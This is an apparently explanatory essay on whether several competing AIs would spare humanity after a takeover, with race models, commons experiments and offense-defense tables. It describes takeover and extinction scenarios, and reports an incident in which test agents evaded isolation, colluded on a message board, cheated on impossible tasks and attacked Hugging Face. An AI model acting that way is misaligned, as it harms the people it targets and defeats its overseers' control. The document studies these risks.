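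The result therefore depends heavily on the first step. If a sceptic puts the chance of a motive at 10% and doesn't change the second step, the chance that most people survive falls from 68% to 8%.

In the comments, Greenblatt later estimated two motives separately. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, enough to allow a delay of about six months. (Elsewhere in the same discussion, he put the chance of slight kindness at roughly 50%.) He gave a 75% chance that outside payment would be enough, provided the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for something else. If the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agrees that they are correlated, and some AIs won't care about such trades. If only half of them did, the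 84% would drop to about 59%.

If a reader gives no weight to rewards from outside, the chance that the AI has no motive to spare people rises from 15% to 65%, and the risk of extinction rises with it. Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people to about 35%, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%.

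None of these figures is specific to a single ruling AI. Greenblatt gives three main reasons why a slight motive might not be enough. The AI may be impatient. It may never get round to such a tiny priority, much as human organisations rarely do well at small tasks unrelated to their main work. Or several AIs may be racing to build industry and unable to agree to slow down. A ruling AI has no rivals to race, so the risk from it should be somewhat lower than his 15%, but he doesn't say how much of the 20% comes from races.

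## How does competition change the cost of keeping humans alive?

A ruling AI would lose almost nothing if keeping humans alive delayed it by a few days. But Christiano notes in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that one party in a conflict can lose much of its share through the same delay. AIs fighting each other may have to build fast, or take resources from humans, to win. He considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, ahead of an AI that doesn't care about us and kills us for our resources.

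In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt makes an exception for AIs that race and can't coordinate, but it applies only if sparing humans would take a substantial fraction of each AI's resources. Neither he nor Christiano works out how large that fraction would be.

### What a pause costs when a rival keeps going

Here is a simple model, made up for this comparison and not taken from either of them. Two AIs have equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its industry every *D* years. In the end, each gets a share of all resources that matches its share of industry. One of them stops growing for a time *t* to keep humans alive, then carries on at the old rate. After *T* years, the AI that never stopped has grown by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*), and the AI that paused has grown by 2^((*T* − *t*)/*D*). The share of the AI that paused is therefore

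2^((*T* − *t*)/*D*) / [2^(*T*/*D*) + 2^((*T* − *t*)/*D*)] = 1 / (1 + 2^(*t*/*D*))

The two AIs' shares don't depend on how long both go on growing, so the AI that paused never makes up the loss. If industry doubles once a year, a month's pause leaves that AI with 48.6% of the total instead of 50%, about 3% less than it would have had. If industry doubles once a month, the same pause leaves it with a third instead of half.

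| Pause | Loss with no rival | Equal rival, doubling every 35 years | Equal rival, doubling every year | Equal rival, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.003% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08% | 3% | 33% |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% | 33% | 99.95% |
| 3 years | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3% | 78% | practically everything |

Doubling every 35 years means growing by 2% a year, roughly as fast as energy use grew over the industrial era. The losses in that column match those of a lone AI that discounts the future at 1% a year. For short pauses, an equal rival has the same effect as a discount rate of half its growth rate. Competition can therefore make a perfectly patient AI act impatiently. If its rival doubled every year, it would act as if it discounted the future at about 35% a year.

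Having any rival at all matters much more than having many. For a short pause, the loss is roughly

(share of industry that others hold) × 0.69 × *t*/*D*

If a hundred equal competitors each double once a year, one that pauses for a month loses 5.6%, less than twice what it would lose with only one equal rival. An AI with 99% of the world's industry would lose only 0.06%, but that is about 35 million times what it would lose with no rival. An AI that far ahead could perhaps force its rival to stop growing, which would give it a decisive advantage and reduce the loss from a month's pause to one part in 60 billion, the same as with no rival.

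The numbers for the fastest race are probably too high. Christiano expects the delay to shrink to hours or days if AI becomes powerful very suddenly, so a month-long pause may be unrealistic when the doubling time is also a month. An AI that paused for one day at that speed would lose 1%. But in the model, a small industrial lead stays small. If such a lead let one AI defeat the other in a war, the AI that paused could lose everything.

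### How much would a competitor have to care?

An AI with no rival would pause for a month to keep humans alive if it were willing to give up one part in 60 billion of its resources for them. If it had an equal rival and both doubled their resources every year, it would have to be willing to give up 3% of all it could have, nearly two billion times as much, for the same pause.

An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive could pause for five years if it ruled alone, but for only a tenth of a second if it had an equal rival. Even if it would give up a thousandth, the level above which Greenblatt counts a motive as strong, it could pause for only about one day against that rival.

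Even an AI that cared enough about people to stop growing might do little to protect them, because its rival's industry can ruin the Earth on its own. If one of the two AIs stops growing for good and the other continues, total industry on Earth reaches any given level at most one doubling later than it otherwise would. If industry doubles every year, the AI that stopped has given up almost its whole future to give people at most one more year on a habitable planet. It could use that year to build shelters, but it can't save the farmland unless it can also make its rival stop.

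If both AIs pause for the month, each loses only one part in 60 billion, but if one breaks the pause, it gains 3%. Two AIs that would each give up a millionth of their resources for humans would both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each would do better by breaking the pause, whatever the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each act in their own interest both end up worse off. If the AIs would give up more than 3%, each has reason to keep the pause as long as the other does. Neither has reason to pause alone, so they still need some way to trust each other.

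### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes such a race in its central story, which Critch calls the Production Web. Tech companies start selling software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry, and within a few years software and robots replace most of the other staff too. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone else. People receive cheap goods and generous redundancy pay, which makes it hard to persuade a court that the firms are doing harm.

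In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules too or fall behind. By the time people agree that the firms are working against human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until nobody can survive.

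Critch tells this slow story three times. He changes whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks keep up with the automated firms, but the ending is always the same. He thinks the pressure to produce drives the outcome no matter which company takes which step, so correcting or switching off one AI might not prevent it. (Christiano thinks the story depends on AIs that don't really serve their owners.)

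The fast version takes little more than a year to reach the same point. A company releases free bargaining software and a new digital currency. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which in this scenario are programs that make business deals on their own. Within six months the DAOs are commissioning mines and factories, and within a year they are giving away houses. Early in the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out.

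If every factory kept that up, their number would multiply by six each day, doubling about every nine hours. One factory would become 13 billion in thirteen days, nearly one for every hectare of land on Earth. In the story, this growth takes months, which seems more realistic, since the factories would run short of materials. At the full sixfold rate, a DAO that paused for one day while two equal rivals carried on would drop from a third of all industry to a thirteenth.

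When one of the three gets ahead, they avoid a fight by agreeing to a treaty that divides the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. If each DAO were certain its borders would hold forever, it would effectively be alone in its sector and would lose almost nothing by pausing for a month. But they think there might be a war later, so each one still expands and fortifies its sector as quickly as it can.

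### Does competition favour the AIs that build fastest?

Critch accepts that a single AI could also cover the Earth with factories. He thinks this might be more likely with several AIs, because competition selects for companies and other organisations that produce things quickly. A reviewer of his essay doubts that economies are this efficient. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates everything. These are reasons to expect a slower race, but they would probably matter less once most customers were automated firms.

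Greenblatt points out that rapid expansion happens even if only some of the AIs want it, unless the AIs coordinate or the others actively fight it. For example, if AIs that start with 1% of the world's industry double what they have every year while the others don't grow, they overtake all the others combined in under seven years.

However, selection has limited time to work. It takes about 44 doublings to get from humanity's present energy use to the entire output of the Sun, and growth should slow after that because the next stars are light-years away. Suppose AIs that spend part of their growth on humans start with half of all industry. If this makes them grow 5% more slowly than the others, their share falls to 18% by the time the Sun is fully in use. If it makes them grow 0.1% more slowly, their share falls only to 49%. Competition would therefore displace few of the AIs that help humans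 unless helping slows their growth substantially.

Competition could interfere less with many of an AI's other aims than with keeping humans alive, because a patient AI can postpone those aims. If it wants to build monuments, it can compete as hard as possible for a century and build them afterwards. It can't postpone keeping humans alive, because they would die during that century if nobody met their needs.

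### What would weaken the argument

If growth is slow, an AI loses much less by pausing. At 2% a year, an AI that pauses for a month while an equal rival keeps growing loses 0.08%, which an AI with Greenblatt's strong motive would accept. That is still about 50 million times what a lone AI would lose, so slow growth doesn't help much if the AIs care only slightly about humans. The main benefit of slow growth is that rivals would have centuries in which they could negotiate, since waste heat would take 420 years at that rate to cause a moist greenhouse.

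The race might also end early. Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. A race that ends after one or two doublings probably won't make the Earth uninhabitable through industry alone, so human survival would then depend on the winning AI's goals.

Resources in space make less difference than one might hope, at least at first, because the AIs need industry on Earth to get there. In the earlier example, an AI that protected the Earth fell three doublings behind. A lone AI would lose almost nothing from that delay, but an AI with an equal rival would end up with a ninth of everything instead of half. Distance doesn't help the slower AI either, because if both send out ships at the same speed, the one that starts a month earlier reaches every galaxy first.

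Once most of the industry is in space, Earth matters much less. If an AI's industry doubles every year, abandoning the 1% that is on Earth sets it back by only five days, and abandoning a millionth sets it back by 45 seconds. The dangerous period is therefore while the AIs still have most of their factories on Earth. It would be shorter if launching the first ships took only a little industry, because the rivals could then leave before they had done much damage.

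Sparing humans may not require a pause, and this is the argument's biggest weakness when the question is extinction. Under the earlier assumptions about lamps and crops, growing one person's food indoors takes 20 kilowatts of electricity, so feeding eight billion people would take 160 terawatts. By the time waste heat is enough to cause a moist greenhouse, two equal rivals would each be using about 43,000 terawatts. An AI that supplied all 160 terawatts while growing as fast as it could would end up with about 0.2% less than it otherwise would. That figure includes the effect of continuing to use 160 terawatts every year afterwards, which matters less as the industry grows.

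Food for ten thousand people would take only 200 megawatts, and the AI would lose about two billionths. Building and cooling the shelters would add to this, and starting three doublings earlier would make the loss eight times as large. Even if the total were a hundred times higher, it would still be far below the 3% lost in a month's pause. A race could easily make saving everyone too great a sacrifice, even though saving a small group would still take very little. The race argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect mass death than to expect extinction. Extinction would also require that no AI cares enough to make even this small sacrifice, or that rivals destroy the shelters.

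Finally, the rivals might make a binding agreement to pause together. If they can enforce it, they are in the same position as a lone AI, and caring about human survival at one part in 60 billion is again enough. They would have to detect cheating fairly quickly, because an AI that secretly kept building for a month would gain 3% at one doubling a year.

Even if AIs can make agreements with one another, they might not use those agreements to help humans. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that several AIs could agree to split the universe, including the gains from taking apart the Earth's living matter, and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another replies that it isn't clear why AIs would find it easier to coordinate with one another than with humans. If the first commenter is right, having several AIs is as dangerous as having one with the same goals, unless at least one of the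 several wants humans to live.

### Experiments with shared resources

Researchers have tested whether groups of AI agents can share a resource without using it up. The agents are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, acting as fishers or electricity users. The experiments can test whether AIs keep within a limit when it is in their own interest, but they are a poor guide to human extinction because the agents live off the resource themselves. A fisher who plans ahead leaves fish in the lake so that it can catch them next year. A machine has no such reason to preserve farmland, and planning ahead may lead it to pave the land over because solar panels will be worth more to it next year.

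*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has five copies of a model share a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. The paper tests fifteen models on this and two similar problems. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for a full year in 53.3% of runs, and most of the models never did. GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33.3% when the researchers added a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit.

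Much of this failure seems to come from poor reasoning. When the models had to decide how much to fish without discussion, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Reminding them what would happen if everyone took too much helped the groups last four months longer on average. The models are also long out of date.

A more recent experiment comes closer to comparing one manager with several. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model drew on a shared electricity reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. The agents couldn't talk to each other. Each was told to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for the whole group. They kept the reserve healthy when it could refill as fast as they needed, but emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when they needed 20% more than it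 could replace. More than 90% of the shortfall came in the second half of the run, so the agents were harming their own later supply.

The researchers also calculated that a single planner acting for all four users would preserve the reserve. Four selfish users would preserve it too if each valued the next round 95% as much as the current one. At 90%, the planner would still preserve the reserve, but the selfish users would drain it, much as the AI agents did. In the calculation, therefore, dividing control did harm only when the users were fairly impatient. The experiment never put a single AI model in charge of the whole reserve, and such a model might have drained it too. When the models reasoned for longer, one of the three model families did much better and the other two did not.

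Having one powerful party doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) builds on a laboratory experiment with people, in which one member of each group, the "king", can take whatever the others leave in a shared pool. Groups that cooperated under equal rules stopped cooperating when they had a king. The comparison with a ruling AI is loose, because the king has subjects who can hold back, and an AI that runs all industry does not. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) starts thirty AI agents either under one centre or independently, but then lets them leave the centre or set up new ones. Neither starting point has to last, so it is a study of how groups organise themselves.

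*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests Critch's claim about selection more closely. The researchers asked three models to write strategies for sharing a resource, some to benefit the group and some to benefit the player. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever kind of strategy earned more. When the users played in groups of four, their total earnings ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, the figure was only 15%, and selfish strategies took over. The researchers think small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only cooperators, who earn so much that others copy them.

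The players in that simulation are anonymous and can't talk, so they can't make agreements. The study also compares few players with many, but has no case with only one. In the market-share example above, most of the damage comes from going from one AI to two.

Agreements among AIs have had mixed results. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write their own rules for a shared fishery. When fish were plentiful, doing so raised the share of runs in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the fishery could not feed everyone, the advantage disappeared. AIs competing for shares of the universe may be closer to the second case, even with plenty of resources, because one can gain a larger share only if another loses some of its own.

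## Do more AIs make it likelier that humans have a protector, or a destroyer?

Sparing humans puts an AI at a greater disadvantage when it has competitors. A world with several AIs also has more chances of including one that wants to protect people or one that will ruin the planet. Which of these matters more depends on how many human-friendly AIs it takes to keep people alive.

Here is an invented example. Suppose there are *n* equally powerful AIs, and each turns out human-friendly with probability *q*, independently of the others. A single ruling AI causes extinction with probability 1 − *q*. If one friendly AI among the *n* is enough to protect humans, they die out only when none is friendly, which has a probability of

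(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one unfriendly AI is enough to kill everyone, humans survive only when all *n* are friendly, and the probability of extinction is

1 − *q*ⁿ

With *q* at 30%, a single AI has a 70% chance of causing extinction. With five AIs, the chance of extinction is 17% if one protector is enough to save humanity, and 99.8% if one destroyer is enough to end it.

The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* says that in a world of many AIs, numerous actors could threaten civilisation with AI-enhanced biotechnology or cyberattacks, and any one of them might be enough. It also warns that putting all of the technology in one place creates a single point of failure. The essay doesn't quantify either danger and concludes only that worlds with many AIs deserve more attention.

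Having more AIs may make industrial expansion more likely to ruin the planet but less likely to kill every human. Greenblatt points out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a fast expansion needs only some of the AIs unless the others stop it, so one destroyer may be enough to ruin the farmland. But one protector may be enough to prevent extinction by sheltering a small group, provided its rivals leave the shelter alone.

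### How many of the five must be friendly?

Between the two extremes, humans might need two, three or four friendly AIs out of five. If they need two, extinction happens when none is friendly (16.8%) or exactly one is (5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 36.0%), which totals 53%. The table shows the results for other requirements and other values of *q*.

| Friendly AIs needed | *q* = 10% | *q* = 30% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
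|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ruling AI | 90% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 59% | 17% | 3% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 92% | 53% | 19% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 84% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 99.95% | 97% | 81% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.999% | 99.8% | 97% | 41% |

If each AI has a 30% chance of being a protector, five AIs are safer than one when humans need two protectors, but more dangerous when they need three. At 10%, five AIs are slightly more dangerous even when humans need only two. At 90%, five are safer even when humans need four. The number of protectors humans would actually need depends mainly on the resources it takes to stop an attacker or a polluter.

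Larger groups of AIs make the outcome more certain, whether it is survival or extinction. Suppose each of a hundred AIs has a 30% chance of being friendly. The chance of extinction is about 1% if humans need 20 protectors and about 98% if they need 40.

Someone might be sure that one of the two extremes is right without knowing which. That person should prefer five competing AIs, each with a 30% chance of being a protector, to one dominant AI with the same chance if they think there is more than a 36% chance that one protector is enough. With a very large number of competing AIs, that threshold falls to 30%, the same as *q*.

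Using the same *q* for both worlds, however, understates the risk from competing AIs, because a patient ruling AI needs less concern for humans to spare them than an AI with rivals does. On Greenblatt's guesses (85% for at least a slight motive, 30% for a strong one), a ruling AI that needs only a slight motive causes extinction 15% of the time. Five rivals that each have a 30% chance of a strong motive cause it 17% of the time if one protector is enough, and 53% of the time if humans need two. This comparison is rough because Greenblatt wasn't estimating the motives of separate rivals. Without payment from outside, the single AI would be back at 65%, but the 30% would probably fall as well.

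### What if the AIs are all alike?

The calculations so far treat each AI's values as independent, but there are reasons to expect the AIs to resemble each other. Training a powerful AI costs far more than running one, so most organisations will probably rent or copy an existing system. Those that train their own have good reason to imitate whatever worked for the leader, since a failed attempt would be very expensive. Developers also use their current AIs to help build the next ones, which could pass on the same values.

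On the other hand, companies adapt AIs to different jobs. AIs with a common origin could still end up with different values if this adaptation changes what they care about, but they probably won't if companies are only telling finished AIs which tasks to do.

Suppose all developers use much the same methods, and there is a 25% chance that the methods work well. If they do, each AI has a 90% chance of being friendly. If they don't, each has a 10% chance. On average, an AI still has a 30% chance of being friendly (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%), so the risk from a single AI remains 70%. With five AIs, the risk is a weighted average of the 90% and 10% columns above. When one protector is enough, for example, it is

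0.25 × 0.001% + 0.75 × 59% ≈ 44%

| Friendly AIs needed | Independent AIs | AIs with shared methods | AIs with identical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 17% | 44% | 70% |
| 2 of 5 | 53% | 69% | 70% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| 4 of 5 | 97% | 77% | 70% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.8% | 85% | 70% |

The more alike the AIs are, the less their number matters. Similarity is bad for humans if one or two protectors would be enough, because the AIs are more likely to all be unfriendly. If humans need three or more protectors, similarity is good for them, because the AIs are also more likely to all be friendly. Five independent AIs include both friendly and unfriendly ones 83% of the time, compared with 41% for five AIs with shared methods. If all the AIs have identical values, there is never a friendly one to defend humans against an unfriendly one.

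Adding more AIs can still help if the shared methods fail only partly. If one protector is enough, going from five AIs to twenty cuts the risk under shared methods from 44% to 9%, because each AI has a 10% chance of being friendly even when the methods fail. But if a failure leaves every AI unfriendly, adding more won't help.

If forty companies all use one model, they could therefore race like forty competitors, while humans get only one chance that the model cares about them. Shared values would not guarantee that the companies cooperate. Humans are very similar and still fight wars. Two copies of an AI can also want opposite things if each wants its own owner to win.

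### How similar are the values of today's models?

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) tested ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, on 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit about work, money, study, relationships and ethics. Each possible answer expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The results for every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. Between pairs of people, the correlation ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

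The contrast with people is probably smaller than it looks, because each person answered about 110 questions while most models answered 75,000, so chance affected the people's profiles much more. The average profile of the 47 people also matched that of the models at 0.99. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the answers available, if sensible advice tends to express certain values. When the models filled in a questionnaire about their own values, the results had a correlation of only 0.32 with their choices in the dilemmas.

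In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used AI to write more than 300,000 requests that force a model to favour one good principle over another, then compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. For most values, priorities differed by developer. Anthropic's models favoured ethical responsibility, for example, while those from OpenAI and xAI favoured efficiency. The researchers designed difficult requests to find disagreement, so these counts don't measure how often the models disagree in ordinary use.

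Both results can be right. If two models each choose honesty over loyalty in 60% of dilemmas, their profiles are identical, but they could disagree on up to 80% of the dilemmas. Human survival may depend on one decision, such as whether to stop building for a month, and matching profiles are weak evidence that two AIs would make the same choice.

There are some signs that models are becoming more alike. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models have more similar preferences than smaller ones do, and suggests that shared training data is one cause. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that 105 models converge on similar answers. It also reports that recent models give nearly identical rankings on the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, where they choose between pairs of people, companies or countries, for instance by saying whose growing influence they would welcome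 more.

Developers can still push their models in different directions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive models in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and found that values became more tightly clustered within each family. But the training that turns a raw model into an assistant shifted different models' values in different directions. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* compared 22 models' reports about themselves and found that xAI's Grok models were an exception in resisting changes that would make them better aligned with humans, once the analysis allowed for how pleasant the wording sounded. The post acknowledges that such answers might reflect what a model learned to say more than what it values.

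AIs can also behave similarly for different reasons. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and found three values that all the models adopted. Safety was not one of them, although all the models behaved safely. Grok and two OpenAI models wrote about safety as something they valued, but Anthropic's Claude models treated it as an operating rule. If AIs behave well for different reasons, they may be less likely to all stop behaving well at once.

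Different models can also make the same mistake about what people value. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, showed nine models the choices of an imaginary user who always picked, say, an AI that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. They then swapped the styles and asked which AI the user would pick. The models predicted that the user would follow the value only 30% of the time and the style the rest of the time. All nine did worse than chance. The test measures how models interpret someone else's choices, not the models' own preferences.

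None of these studies measures whether an AI would give up resources to keep humans alive, so their results don't give a value for *q* or for the correlation between AIs. They do make full independence look implausible.

### Protectors with the same blind spots

Even friendly AIs could fail together if they all overlook the same danger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents based on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions shared faults, so running several side by side would give less protection than one might expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways.

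Choosing models from more companies may not solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI agents trading in financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

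*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Under the study's measure of error, a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they all reason differently, so the figures probably overstate how similarly the models think.

### Hundreds of copies in one attack

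In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.) Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of another.

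Copies of a model start with the same dispositions, so hundreds of copies provide far fewer than hundreds of separate chances of finding a protector. Suppose that before the incident someone had estimated that each agent had an even chance of joining such an attack. If the agents were independent, you would expect about half to join. Because they are copies, the outcome is more like a single coin toss for the whole group, with nearly all or nearly none joining. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined.

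Shared dispositions were only one reason. The agents could also recruit each other, and many were looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. The agents on the message board were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so we can't infer from the 90% what a typical copy would have done.

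Wijk and colleagues describe one copy that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. But merely refusing to take part does not make an AI a protector, and the attack went ahead without it.

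## Could a minority of human-friendly AIs keep Earth habitable?

Suppose human-friendly AIs together hold a tenth of the world's industry and weapons. They could try to shut down every large polluter, keep people alive in sealed habitats while the other AIs ruin the rest of the Earth, or pay the other AIs to limit the damage. If a single hostile AI ruled, no other AI would have the power to attempt any of these. Among competing AIs they might work, but the three methods need very different shares of total power.

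### Stopping every large polluter

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender has to spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) mentions an old military rule of thumb that attackers need about three times the defenders' strength at the point where they try to break through. Suppose, very crudely, that the same ratio decides whole wars and that all the other AIs fight together against the friendly ones. The friendly AIs could then hold their own territory with more than a quarter of all military power.

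Friendly AIs could protect fields and rivers by holding territory, but not the air, because heat and toxic gases from any factory spread around the planet. To keep the air fit for people, they would have to attack their rivals' territory and shut down the factories there. If attackers need more than three times the defenders' strength to win, the friendly AIs would need more than three quarters of all military power.

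More generally, if an attacker needs *b* times the defender's strength, friendly AIs need 1/(1 + *b*) of the total strength to hold their own territory and *b*/(1 + *b*) to stop everyone else.

| Strength an attacker needs, relative to the defender | Share needed to hold one's own territory | Share needed to stop all other polluters |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 25% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Three times | 25% | 75% |
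| Ten times | 9% | 91% |

The share of power that friendly AIs need to defend their own land and the share they need to stop polluters elsewhere always add up to 100%, so anything that makes their land easier to defend makes polluters harder to stop. A minority can stop polluters worldwide only if attacking is easier than defending, and in that case a hostile minority of the same size could destroy the friendly AIs.

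The table is too pessimistic if polluters don't help each other. At three to one, an alliance with 10% of all military power could defeat a lone polluter with 2%, and might shut down such polluters one at a time. After the first few, though, the rest would have an obvious reason to band together.

Stopping most polluters isn't enough either, because the climate responds to total pollution. If friendly AIs shut down 90% of the world's industry and the remaining 10% doubles every year, the total is back where it started in 3.3 years. If they shut down 99%, it takes 6.6 years. Garfinkel and Dafoe make a similar point about border walls. A wall along a country's whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go round the half. To protect the climate, friendly AIs would likewise have to contain every other party on Earth.

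The friendly AIs could offset some of the damage instead of preventing it. If waste heat reaches 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, they could balance it with a shade in space that blocks 1% of the sunlight. The shade would cover about 1.3 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Peru. But it would have to double each time industry doubled, and after six doublings it would block 64% of the sunlight, leaving little for crops. It would also reduce the output of the rivals' solar panels, and it would do nothing about poisonous gases.

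### What happens when everyone spends more

AIs that run a fast-growing economy could spend far more on attack and defence than any army has. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance changes when both sides increase their spending together. One of their models concerns flaws in software. The defender's systems contain *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If both search at random, the number of flaws that the attacker can still use is, on average,

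*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

When both sides spend more on finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker is left with an average of 1.6 that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops and go through a gap in the defender's line. But a front has a limited length, and only so many troops can usefully fight on each stretch of it, so a large enough army can defend all of it. The pattern depends on the defender having a limited number of places to cover and an advantage at each one. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, though defence against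 drone swarms may.

If rich AIs reach the point where more spending helps defenders, guarding a small place becomes easier, but shutting down a rival's factories becomes harder because the rival can cover its own territory just as thoroughly. In the table above, *b* would rise from three towards ten, increasing the share needed to police the planet.

Arguments about whether good AIs can defeat bad ones are usually about weapons. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) sketches one in which someone warns that AI will help anybody make a bioweapon, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun answers that his good AI will take down the rogue one. Tabarrok's own view is that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes. Even if he is right about weapons, that wouldn't help much with pollution, because the AIs protecting humans would have to attack the polluters.

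### Sealed habitats on a ruined Earth

Keeping people alive indoors takes far less power than policing the planet. By the time waste heat from the world's industry causes a moist greenhouse, growing food indoors for all eight billion people would take about 0.2% of the energy that industry uses, based on the earlier figures. The friendly AIs would also have to build, cool and defend the habitats.

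A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, probably by the researcher Carl Shulman, makes defence sound like a small matter. It discusses giving every person several AI guards, which could also help run the humans' habitat. Even if each person's guards used a kilowatt, ten times as much as a human body, guarding eight billion people would take 8 terawatts, about 0.01% of the power industry would be using by then.

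Those guards would be there to stop people from building a rival AI, and people are no match for them. But the number of guards needed to protect people from other AIs depends on the forces those AIs send. If the rivals' armies double every year, the number of guards may have to double too.

However, the rivals have little reason to attack a habitat with everything they have. Suppose that capturing it would gain them resources worth *v*, and that they need *b* times the defenders' spending to succeed. The attack loses them more than it gains if the defenders spend more than

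*v* / *b*

If habitats for everyone use 0.2% of the world's energy and *b* is three, the friendly AIs need to spend only about 0.07% of the world's resources on defending them. A friendly party with 1% of the world's industry could supply both the food and the defense. This calculation holds only for rivals that want resources. A rival that wants humans dead, or wants to cripple the friendly AIs before a larger war, would be willing to spend more on an attack than the habitats are worth.

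Habitats would also have to withstand the heat from the other AIs' industry. By the formula for waste heat, one more doubling of that heat after a moist greenhouse starts would raise the average surface temperature to 87 °C, and a second doubling would raise it to 131 °C. Shelters get harder to cool as the air outside heats up. But machines need cooling too, so even AIs with no interest in people have some reason to stop before the planet gets that hot. If the other AIs started to take the Earth apart for materials, the habitats would have to move into space.

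This prevents extinction, and also mass death if the friendly AIs are rich enough, but it doesn't keep the Earth habitable in the ordinary sense.

### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for less drastic protection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He criticises a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides that the remaining people are in its way and releases a dozen engineered diseases. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

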